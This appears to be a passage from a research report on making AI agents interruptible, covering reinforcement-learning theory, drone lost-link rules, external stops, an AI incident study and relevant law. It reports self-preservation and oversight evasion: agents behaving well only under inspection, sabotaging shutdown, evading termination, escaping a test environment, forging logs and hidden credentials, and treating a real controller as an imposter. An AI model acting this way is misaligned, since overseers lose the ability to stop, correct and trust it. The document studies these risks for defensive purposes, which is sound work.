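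Evolution strategies scored highest in the first experiment by behaving well under inspection and exploiting the flawed reward afterwards. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa were repeatedly caught and scored close to −3. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two are still the better agents, because a supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

### What an agent misjudges when it ignores overrides

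The whisky column shows the downside of indifference. Q-learning assumes that the agent will carry out its own future choices, so it leaves the off switch alone but also drinks the whisky. A warehouse robot that learned this way would take a shortcut that wrecks its steering, then value every later trip as if it could still steer.

Langlois and Everitt's remedy is to log the intended action after the whisky and the executed action after a stop. Q-learning will then avoid the whisky and still leave the switch alone. This works only for modifications that depend on what the policy would do in the current state. It also requires the robot or its designer to identify the cause of a modification, which engineers call isolating the fault, before deciding whether to learn from it.

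Scheduled stops pose a similar problem. Orseau and Armstrong consider a robot that people switch off for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The robot should not resist, but it should put down its load at 1:55. If it acts as if no stop were coming, it will be switched off in the middle of the aisle. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled stops may need a completely different solution.

A deeper difficulty is that "Safely Interruptible Agents" assumes the designer has already given the robot the right reward. A stop caused by rain is not evidence about whether fetching boxes is worthwhile, so the robot should learn nothing from it. But supervisors also stop robots for doing something wrong. A robot that learns nothing from those stops will repeat the mistake whenever nobody is there to stop it.

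Current work on robot learning mostly takes the opposite approach and uses interventions as training data. *Q-OIL* (2026) lists methods that imitate the human's corrections, turn them into rewards or add them to the experience from which the robot learns. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives the robot a negative reward when a person intervenes. RLIF deliberately teaches the robot to avoid interventions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent.

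Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested RLIF on simulated machines with an emergency stop. In one task, the supervisor stopped a spacecraft if it descended too quickly near the ground. The craft learned to avoid stops by never approaching the ground, so it never landed. Pronovost and colleagues prove that avoiding interventions is enough only when the supervisor's stops nearly determine the right behaviour. Only the best policy avoids all stops if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but many useless policies do too if a stop rules out just one bad move. Their own method keeps the new policy close to an earlier one that encodes some knowledge of the task, and the craft lands when trained this way. None of these agents could disable its stop, so the experiments show that agents learn to avoid situations that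 lead to stops, not that they sabotage the stop itself.

As a middle course, a robot can copy what the supervisor did after taking over without counting the takeover itself as a loss. Pronovost and colleagues note that a robot that learns only by copying corrections may learn to recover from its mistakes but not to avoid them. That weakness seems acceptable if the overseer's main worry is that the robot will resist being stopped.

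### Finite training and the return of control

The theorems cover only what an agent learns in the limit, so interruptions can still distort its behaviour for any finite length of time. Richard Möhn tested Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa on the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. The program stopped the cart whenever it moved more than 1 unit to the right, and both learners shifted away from that side. After at least 156 rounds of training with 200 attempts each, the average position moved from −0.074 to −0.160 for Q-learning and from −0.056 to −0.116 for Sarsa.

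This doesn't contradict the proof. Möhn's interruption ended the attempt instead of switching the cart to another policy, so the learner lost all later reward and could learn to associate that loss with moving right. Möhn also didn't use the schedule for θ, and calls the results inconclusive, partly because it was unclear whether they had stabilized. The experiment does show that a designer can't cut short the runs of an ordinary Q-learning program and expect the theorem to apply.

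A larger test concerns what happens after the overseer hands control back. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extended Langlois and Everitt's model to agents that see only part of their surroundings. They trained a simulated drone to fly between ten moving obstacles. The drone's policy has a memory because its information about the obstacles is patchy and often out of date. During training, a supervisor sometimes took over the steering for 5 to 20 steps. The learning rule gave the drone neither credit nor blame for manoeuvres it had proposed but not flown.

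The override still caused harm. Conrad and colleagues compared pairs of flights with identical starting conditions, one with an override and one without. In 15% of pairs, the interrupted drone collided after regaining control but its uninterrupted twin did not. Part of the harm came from the drone's memory. Copying the interrupted drone's memory into the twin, without changing the twin's position, raised the twin's collision rate by 4.6%. Erasing the memory when control returned made matters worse, because it also erased what the drone knew about the traffic.

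Three new designs cut the rate of such collisions to 4 to 6% by giving the drone a signal that someone had replaced its last action, along with the action it had proposed. Flights without interruptions were no worse. In a small trial with one human operator, the interrupted drone failed while its uninterrupted twin succeeded in about 65% of pairs with the ordinary design. With the new designs, this happened in 21 to 25% of pairs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which cites Orseau and Armstrong for stop mechanisms in general, likewise recommends procedures for resuming safely after an unwarranted stop.

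This is the best evidence that an agent can know about an override without learning to resist it, though the experiment did not really test resistance. The overrides in training came at random times, so the drone could do little to avoid them. The learning rule would not have prevented avoidance in general either, since an action taken just before a takeover still gets credit or blame for what happens during it.

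### Agents that plan, and agents built on language models

Q-learning is indifferent to stops because of the maximum in its update rule. An agent that plans with a model of its supervisor has no such rule to keep stops from affecting its choices. If it knows that half its trips into aisle 7 end in a halt, it can work out that sorting is worth more (1.8) than driving and delivering (about 1.67). *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws Langlois and Everitt's model as a diagram of causes and effects, and concludes that ignoring what one knows about the override mechanism is generally suboptimal. The agent in that diagram doesn't see whether an override has occurred when it makes a decision, but knowing how overrides work is enough to change its best policy.

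Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent also plans, but they treat the switch that forces its actions as part of the agent, not part of the world it models, so it plans as if it will always carry out its own choices. A planner that studies its own program, or reads about its supervisor's habits, can put the switch back into its model of the world. A designer would then need to give it some reason to leave the switch alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which builds on small models of shutdown called off-switch games, proposes explicitly scoring whether a human's "off" command would still turn the agent off.

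The theorems apply even less directly to agents built on language models. Such an agent has no finite table of states that it revisits infinitely often, and it may meet a given situation only once. Developers commonly train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise reward. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all methods that search for policies directly can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried a basic policy-gradient method and found that it behaved unlike the four algorithms in their table, but they left the explanation to later work. Even without further training, a language model can read in its transcript that somebody stopped it and change its plans within the same task.

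Users often want an agent to adapt when they interrupt it. If a customer corrects the delivery address halfway through an order, an agent that carries on as if never interrupted sends the parcel to the wrong house. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) uses "interruptible" for web agents that adapt when a user changes the request partway through a task. It measures how often an agent achieves the new goal within a given number of actions after the interruption, and finds that most of the adaptation happens within about ten actions.

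## The case for agents that detect interruptions and report them

An agent can learn the wrong lesson when someone interrupts a different agent. The proofs that a single learner can be made indifferent to its own interruptions don't cover this case, and the main fix requires every agent to know when an interruption has happened. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues describe the problem and this fix in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, starting with an example of two self-driving cars.

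Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind, on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn as they drive. They earn reward for making good time and lose some for getting too close to the car in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind, because he fears a collision. Bob never takes over. Adam's braking slows Bob's car, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, which loses it a little reward but keeps Adam from braking. When it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't do so safely because Bob's car is too close.

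Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's car gets a reward of 1 for each stretch of road it drives at full speed and 0 if Adam brakes, and that tailgating reduces the reward by 0.2. If Adam brakes on 40% of the stretches where Bob's car keeps its distance and never brakes when it tailgates, keeping its distance earns 0.6 on average and tailgating earns 0.8. Without interruptions, keeping its distance would earn 1 and tailgating would still earn 0.8. Nobody has overridden Bob's car, so its log has nothing to correct, and the maximum in Q-learning's update rule doesn't help because the interruption changes the reward the car receives.

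### Dynamic safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares a learner with the best policy in a world without interruptions. When several agents learn at once, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and the agents' policies may never stop changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore put a condition on each learning step instead of on the final policy.

A group of agents has dynamic safe interruptibility if two things hold for every trigger and every interruption policy. First, the probability θ that a triggered interruption takes effect can rise to 1 slowly enough for the agents to keep trying every action in every state. Second, for each agent,

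P(Qₜ₊₁ | all tables at t, sₜ, aₜ, θₜ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | all tables at t, sₜ, aₜ)

where Qₜ₊₁ is that agent's table of values after the step, sₜ is the state and aₜ is the action. Once the tables, state and action are known, θ gives no further help in predicting what the agent will learn from the step.

The condition covers what an agent learns from each visit to a state, but not how often the agent visits it. Interruptions can still make agents visit some states more than others. If the agents could settle into several different patterns of behaviour, this may make one pattern more likely.

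### Joint action learners and independent learners

A joint action learner keeps a separate value for every combination of the agents' actions. Bob's car would have one value for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on, and another for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes. Adam's braking lowers only the second value.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint action learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if they explore enough and use a "neutral" learning rule. A rule is neutral if its update doesn't use θ and the recorded experience doesn't depend on θ given the state, the joint action and the tables. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because it records the next action, which an interruption may have forced. These learners have to observe that the front car braked, but not whether a person made it brake.

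The drawback is that the table must cover every joint action, and five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 of them in every state. The guarantee also covers only the values in the table. If an agent chooses its actions by predicting what the others will do, interruptions can still affect its choices through those predictions.

An independent learner keeps values for its own actions only. Bob's car then has a single entry for keeping its distance, and Adam's braking drags it down. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove the failure with a smaller game. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. If B already prefers 1, then A's choice of 0 pays off only when B explores, happens to pick 0 and escapes interruption:

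P(reward of 1 | A plays 0) = (ε/2)(1 − θ)

where ε is the chance that B explores. With ε at 0.1, A's choice pays off 5% of the time without interruptions and 0.5% of the time when θ is 0.9. What A learns about playing 0 therefore depends on θ, even though Q-learning is a neutral rule.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

The repair adds one signal. At the end of each step, before updating its table, every agent learns whether anybody interrupted any of the agents during that step. If somebody did, the agent discards the step. A button press that fails to take effect doesn't count as an interruption. For Bob's car, the remaining stretches are worth 1 at a distance and 0.8 when tailgating, so the car keeps its distance.

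The proof has to show that deleting interrupted steps doesn't distort the remaining data. An interruption changes how an agent's action is chosen, but not how the road and the cars respond to the actions taken. So, given the state and everyone's actions, the outcome is no evidence of whether the step was interrupted, and the deletions can't favour good outcomes over bad ones. In the remaining steps, all the other agents chose their actions by their own policies, so Bob's car sees the same mixture of behaviour from Adam's car as it would if θ were zero. Enough steps remain for full exploration because the exploration proof counts only uninterrupted steps.

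El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that the agents observe the whole state and that interruptions depend only on it, which avoids the bias Orseau and Armstrong had warned of. If Adam brakes because he has seen ice that the cars' sensors miss, the deletions remove the icy stretches, so both cars will overrate driving fast.

The theorem therefore supports only detection in which agents are told about interruptions. An agent that inferred them from large residuals would be selecting its data by outcome, and would discard real surprises, such as a skid, along with the interruptions. The announced signal can be imperfect, though. Random false alarms only waste data, and in the two-car example, Bob's car goes back to tailgating only if the signal misses more than 37.5% of Adam's interventions at random.

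The published reviews of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* raise some practical doubts. The paper covers only tabular learners and includes no experiments. One reviewer pointed out that cars of different makes may not exchange information at all, and another called the deletion of interrupted steps "overly strong". If people interrupt each agent independently on 5% of steps, deletion leaves a group of ten with 60% of its data and a group of a hundred with 0.6%.

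Sharing the signal also requires some common authority. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems that one organization governs, systems that several organizations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organization could switch on a shared interruption signal itself. Several organizations would have to negotiate one, and in an open environment nobody could make other people's agents send it.

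### Drones that lose their command link

A simpler reason to want detection has nothing to do with learning. An agent that doesn't know it has lost contact with its overseer will carry on with its last instructions while nobody can stop it. Aviation authorities have had to deal with this problem in drones.

A drone receives commands through an uplink and returns its status through a downlink, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) text reprinted in UAS Vision's *FAA Ads UAS to Lost Link Procedures*. The FAA's 2016 notice to US air traffic controllers, *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link*, defines the failure of either one as "lost link". Some drones then switch their transponder, the radio that identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, to code 7400 and fly a preprogrammed route. The FAA moved this rule into its standing order for controllers in 2017, according to its record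 for *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*. Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400 the UK introduces a new code for UAS* reported that Britain had adopted the code too, though the International Civil Aviation Organization had not yet recognized it.

The two links need different kinds of detection. A drone can detect a failed uplink by itself if regular messages stop arriving. If the downlink fails, commands still arrive but the drone's messages don't reach the station. The drone can detect this only if the station normally acknowledges each status report, so that a missing acknowledgment indicates a problem.

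The transponder can still report a lost link because it doesn't use that link. The code also indicates the rough cause. Older drones may send 7600, the general code for radio failure, and the FAA tells controllers in its notice to keep treating those cases as lost links too.

A drone's response to a lost link is meant to be predictable. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a guide for flight instructors, says the plan should include a route, places to circle, altitudes, ways to communicate, and points where the flight can be ended if recovery is impossible. Air traffic controllers need time to clear the way. One FAA study recommends giving them the lost-link information within two minutes and having the drone make no turn for at least four minutes after they receive its route. An AI agent that enters a safe state could likewise announce its next step and, if waiting is safe, wait before taking it.

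These procedures matter most for drones that fly out of their operator's sight. The final US rules for such flights were still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

### Watchdog timers

Machines commonly detect silence with a watchdog timer, which counts down and restarts whenever a healthy signal arrives. If it reaches zero, it triggers a fixed response. Spot uses this principle for the check-ins that keep its motors powered.

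The designer has to choose how much silence to tolerate. Suppose a supervisor's station checks in ten times a second and the radio loses 1% of the messages at random. A watchdog that trips after three missed check-ins in a row will trip by accident about once every 28 hours. One that trips after five will do so about once every 30 years, and a robot moving at half a metre per second will travel only 10 centimetres further before it trips. Real radio losses come in bursts, so both would trip by accident more often in practice. Industry guidance for drones also allows for brief dropouts. Unmanned Airspace describes DO-400, a document from the standards body RTCA, as covering links that are unavailable or interrupted for "an unacceptably long period of time".

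A watchdog can't identify the cause of the silence, so its response has to suit every possible cause, including an intruder who is jamming the radio.

### What a useful report contains

Transponder code 7400 tells controllers little more than what kind of failure has occurred. For a drone that flies away, Pilot Institute's *Lost Link Emergency Procedures* advises the operator to tell air traffic control its last known position, heading and altitude. The overseer of an AI agent needs to know what the agent noticed and what it did next. When the warehouse robot stops unexpectedly, it might send this:

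| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Last normal movement 14:05:12, mismatch detected 14:05:13 |
| Affected channel | Planner to motors; link to supervisor's station working |
| Suspected cause | Authorized stop |
| Confidence | 92%; blown fuse 5%, jammed wheel 2%, intruder 1% |
| Action taken | Stayed still, kept the order, did not retry |

The two times show how long detection took and which records may be unreliable. From the affected channel, the supervisor can identify other commands that may not have arrived as sent. The last field is probably the most useful for oversight. If the robot had reacted to a speed limit by doubling its motor commands, that field would read "doubled motor commands", and the supervisor would know that the controller was cancelling the limit.

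The confidence figures in the table combine past experience with new evidence. Suppose that of the last 100 unexplained halts, 70 were supervisors' stops, 25 were jams, 4 were blown fuses and 1 was an intruder. The robot finds that its motors draw no current. It would find this 95% of the time after a stop, a blown fuse or an intruder's halt, but only 5% of the time after a jam. Multiplying each count by its percentage and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the confidence for each cause.

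The reading nearly rules out a jam, but it doesn't change the 70 to 1 odds of a supervisor over an intruder. The 1% probability of an intruder reflects only how rare intruders have been. A valid signature on the halt command would help tell the two apart, so the robot should report whether there was one. Overseers can also check the robot's figures against their own logs. If the robot is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the causes it reports with 90% confidence will be right.

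### When oversight lags or fails

Two recent hazard analyses apply System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from industrial safety, to AI systems. Analysts draw the system as a loop in which a controller sends commands and receives feedback, then ask how each command could be missing, wrong, badly timed or of the wrong duration, and what could cause each failure.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines a human controller in charge of a system that contains an AI. Commands and feedback can both go missing or arrive late, for ordinary reasons such as limited bandwidth and transmission errors. The human may also be too slow to react in time, and so have to predict what the AI will do, perhaps badly. Reid and colleagues similarly note that the activity of groups of agents can overwhelm oversight faster than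 people can step in.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a model of a typical AI company, built from public documents. When companies specify the delay, a person reviews a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more actions in that time.

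Carlucci and colleagues derive requirements from each hazard. Oversight must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. If oversight falls behind, the system must detect the gap, then slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the agent, audit everything it did during the gap, repair the damage, and change the design before the agent resumes.

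They set similar requirements for shutdown. Nothing in the system may make shutdown or a return to an earlier version impossible. If something does, the company must restore that ability before the agent takes any more safety-relevant actions. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop or isolate the agent by other means, such as cutting its network access or revoking its credentials.

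These requirements apply to the whole system, so they don't by themselves show that the agent should detect interruptions. An agent could still help by counting its actions since the monitor's last acknowledgement and holding back risky ones, much as a drone reacts when it loses its link. But Carlucci and colleagues also require monitoring tools to be independent of the system they monitor, and want people to have access to critical data that no automated component has filtered. An agent's report should therefore include the raw readings, and overseers should have a second source for them.

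The analysis also gives a reason to tell the agent about a stop. An abrupt halt can interrupt a job after the agent has deleted the old data but before it has written the new. The agent may also be holding locks that keep other programs waiting. A few seconds' notice would let it finish or undo the step and release the locks.

These are all possible failures, but neither analysis estimates how often they occur. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft many of their scenarios and present them as candidates for companies to check against their own systems.

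### The detector as an early warning

The same few seconds would help an agent inclined to resist. Carlucci and colleagues also describe an agent that detects the termination signal and takes evasive action before shutdown is complete. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that manipulates the authentication system so it can treat its real controller as an imposter. To an outsider, its refusal would look like a robot properly rejecting an intruder's command.

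Knowing that oversight has lapsed may be even more dangerous, because the agent learns when nobody is watching. Carlucci and colleagues reconstruct a practice in which companies don't tell the model where the gaps in its monitoring are. An agent that could detect every gap would undo that precaution.

Supporters of detection can reply that overseers need reports to find out whether their own channel works. A supervisor who presses stop knows that the button went down, but not that the command reached the right robot. Comparing the supervisor's log with the robot's reports gives four cases:

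| | Robot reports a stop | Robot reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor pressed stop | Command probably arrived | Command lost, sent to the wrong robot, or concealed |
| Supervisor did not press stop | Fault, intruder or false alarm | Normal operation or undetected interference |

Several of the failures that Carlucci and colleagues list would show up as mismatches. The command path may be broken, the command may go to the wrong copy of an agent, or the agent may have moved to another machine without the overseer's knowledge. Overseers can also run drills, stopping agents at random times and checking how many reports arrive, how quickly they arrive, and what cause they give.

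An agent that intends to resist can send the report its overseer expects, so a matching report doesn't prove that the agent has stopped. The overseer also needs a reading that the agent can't alter, such as the current drawn from the battery. The reply is therefore convincing for faults and honest mistakes, but much weaker for a deceptive agent. Experiments are needed to test whether detection leads agents to resist.

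Designers can make a gap in oversight less useful to such an agent by reducing its powers when contact is lost. For example, a coding agent might hold permissions that expire unless a monitor renews them, so that it could do less during an outage than before it. An agent that detected the outage would then learn mainly that it had fewer options. This seems better than relying on the agent never to notice.

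### The cost of false alarms

The warehouse robot's residual test raises an alarm when an error exceeds three times its usual size. With normally distributed noise, this happens by chance on about 0.27% of checks. A robot that checks once a second would raise about ten false alarms an hour, and a hundred robots would raise nearly a thousand. By comparison, Carlucci and colleagues cite one AI developer whose staff review roughly thirty summaries of flagged agent activity a week.

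Overseers who receive that many alarms will stop reading them. Carlucci and colleagues describe how repeated harmless warnings slow people's responses to real ones, and how important signals get lost among routine data. They also note that needless interventions damage trust, making people less willing to issue or comply with the next justified stop.

Requiring several large residuals in a row removes most chance alarms but adds a short delay. Designers can also set different thresholds for different responses. A log entry has little downside, so its threshold can be low, while a message to a supervisor needs better evidence. Refusing a command because it seems to come from an intruder should need the strongest evidence.

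## The case for stops that do not depend on the agent

If an overseer can stop an agent from outside, what the agent notices matters less. A relay between the battery and the motors halts the warehouse robot whether its planner mistakes the stop for a jam, recognizes it as the supervisor's, or expected it. False reports from the agent, the weak point of relying on detection, don't keep the relay from working. An agent that works on computers has no single wire to cut, but it depends on other software to carry out its actions.

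### A request and the program that carries it out

When an agent built on a language model sends an email, the model only writes a request. An ordinary program reads the request, logs in to the mail account and sends the message. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, bases much of its case for external stops on this distinction. A model may produce a command that would block its own shutdown, but the command has no effect unless the program executes it. Because the program is conventional software, conventional measures can stop it.

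Suppose the warehouse company uses an agent to buy supplies. The model writes "order 40 rolls of packing film", and the program places the order using the company's password for the supplier's website. If the overseer has the supplier cancel that password, the model can keep writing orders, but the website will reject them. The agent will probably notice, because the program passes back an error message, but noticing doesn't restore the password. The overseer could instead block the program's access to the ordering tool, disconnect the program from the network or shut down the computers it runs on.

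Telling the model to stop ordering is much less reliable. Perez regards an instruction as one more consideration for the model to weigh, and cites experiments in which models sabotaged a shutdown they had been told to allow.

An external stop can work even when nobody knows whose agent is being stopped. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

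### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six sites where someone can halt a running agent. At each of them, something may carry on afterwards:

| Site | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Organization using the agent | The program, by retrying or finding another tool |
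| The program's server | That organization or a cloud company | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program, with requests already under way |
| Computer chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

Stopping the supplies agent at one site may not be enough. If it also holds a company credit card, it can respond to the cancelled password by buying from another shop. It may also have asked a second agent, with its own password, to find and buy the cheapest film. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for systems that track all the work an agent has delegated, so that an overseer can stop that work too.

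*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the options for dealing with a rogue AI in the United States, from monitoring at the bottom to cutting grid power at the top. Revoking credentials fails if the agent has accounts that no human knows about, and a shutdown by the developer does not stop copies already running on other people's machines. Cutting power is a poor last resort, because neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly, and on-site backup kept data centres running in two recent events when they were disconnected from the grid. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could host it are smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

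Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause many of these failures itself. In their main scenario, an agent built for commercial hacking spends several weeks creating extra credentials and sending its owner false logs. By the time anyone tries to shut it down, there is no complete list of what to switch off. An agent's knowledge may not matter once a complete external stop takes effect, but it can matter a great deal beforehand. The warehouse relay avoids this problem only because the robot has one battery and can't fit another.

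One response is to make operation depend on continued permission. Perez describes proposals for chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorization, much as Spot's motors lose power when a station misses a check-in. An agent that hid from its overseers would run out of computing power unless it could obtain unrestricted chips. The scheme still depends on who decides whether to renew authorization, and on whether the agent can falsify the evidence they use.

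### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety. Their companion guidance on agents includes interruptibility as one of ten principles. This principle requires that people be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent safely at any time and reverse what it has done, and that the agent not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

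Under the guidance, developers should build the controls outside the agent's reasoning, with responses ranging from slowing the agent down to terminating it. The organization using the agent decides what should trigger each response. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. The principle limits what the agent can do about a stop but does not settle what the agent should know about one.

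External controls also help with the opposite problem, an agent that obeys the wrong person. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez wants separate software to check who issued a stop command and whether that person had the authority, so that the agent neither judges the command nor controls its enforcement. For the warehouse robot, this would mean checking the signature on a halt command before it reached the planner.

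### What has stopped AI systems in practice

Perez also examined what, if anything, stopped AI systems that caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. It held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently. Perez excluded 187 of these because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

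Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. The other 241 break down as follows:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Most of the stops came from people and institutions outside the system. This fits the case for external stops, but the study doesn't test them. Only 120 of the incidents involved agents, which Perez defines as systems that pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Only two involved a system that Perez classed as resisting: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept raising a political topic despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is much evidence of how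 well an external stop would work against an agent determined to avoid shutdown.

The 80% also doesn't measure how often stop buttons fail. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. An incident also counts as "no stop" if the company withdrew its system after the harm was complete. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the incident still counted as "no stop".

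The two AI systems that did the coding agreed in 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system involved, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, that is only 0.46 and 0.32. Perez decided some of the disputed cases and settled the rest by rules fixed in advance, which resolved most remaining doubts against the study's own thesis. Resolving those doubts the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the two systems had agreed, and changed five. The finding that most incidents had no stop still looks solid, since it also holds among the 677 incidents that both systems coded identically.

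A second finding is less reliable. Perez judged that a stop was possible but missing in 632 incidents, and that the missing element in 506 of them (80%) was legal authority rather than technology. But the coding rules automatically treated deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as legal gaps, and both AI systems cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting those cases as technical gaps instead would lower the legal share to about 41%.

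The pattern for agents is different and matters more here. In 30 of the 35 incidents where an agent could have had a stop but didn't, the technical means were lacking, mostly in vehicles and robots. The sample is small, and Perez warns that the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable. Still, the pattern suggests that overseers can't assume a suitable external stop already exists.

### What the law requires

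Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. These are the European Union's AI Act, a California law on labelling AI content, a Vietnamese law, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the South Korean instruments provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The stop requirements in the other four apply to a service or a customer's use of it. No instrument in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

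The best-known provision is Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act. It requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider must build this capability, but Perez notes that no public authority has the power to use it and that the Act doesn't define a safe state.

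Many agents may fall outside the rule. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The EU has also postponed the high-risk obligations until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It went to a House subcommittee, and Congress had not enacted it by early October. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut a system down. After an incident of a kind the bill defines, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in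 the meantime.

Neither the binding provisions that Perez reproduces nor Perez's account of the bill specifies what an agent must or must not be told about a stop. The duties to inform apply to people and organizations. For example, a European company that suspends a risky system must notify its provider and the authorities. Under these provisions, an overseer may announce a stop to the agent or conceal it. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends withholding details of oversight from agents so that the agents can't exploit those details, but this is a research proposal with no legal force.

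### Safe states and unfinished work

An external stop can halt a machine and still cause a disaster. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The hand brakes he had applied were too few to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off its fuel and electrical breakers. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

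Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. A warehouse robot can lose motor power safely on a level floor, but perhaps not while lifting a shelf. Stopping a computer agent halfway through replacing data poses a similar problem.

Stopping a widely used model could leave many agents in that position at once. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July. Any agent that relied on those models lost them too, even in the middle of a task.

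Designers can make abrupt stops less damaging without involving the agent. The program can group related steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. Perez also proposes delaying when an action becomes irreversible, for instance by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. Perez would limit these delays to actions whose potential harm justifies waiting. Essential records should be stored where the agent can't alter them.

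Some unfinished work is harder for outsiders to recover. If the supplies agent is halfway through a negotiation, it may hold the only summary of what it has offered. Telling the agent about the stop would help here, but only after reducing what it can do. The overseer could first withdraw the agent's permission to buy, send messages or start other programs, then give it 30 seconds to write a handover note, and finally shut it down. An agent inclined to resist would have few means of doing so, unless it held a credential the overseer had missed.

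## Can an override be hidden? What detection theory proves

An overseer can hide an override from an AI agent only if it is undetectable interference, meaning that everything the agent observes has the same probability distribution as it would have had without the override. Control engineers have worked out when this is possible for an attacker who tampers with a factory or a power grid while a defender tries to detect it. The same mathematics applies to an override, with the overseer in the attacker's place and the agent in the defender's. A proof that tampering is always detectable, which would reassure a security engineer, therefore means that an overseer cannot hide an override.

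### Effects that never reach a sensor

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a machine under interference with linear equations. In their simplest form, these are

dx/dt = A·x + B·u
y = C·x + D·u

where x is the machine's internal state, y is what its sensors report, and u is the interference. The interference can change the machine itself (through B) or the sensor readings (through D). The agent's own commands don't appear, because in a linear system a known command adds the same amount to the readings with or without interference.

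Interference is undetectable if the machine could have produced the same readings without it, perhaps from a different starting state. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the interference excites only the system's zero dynamics, which are changes in its internal state that an input can cause without affecting the readings.

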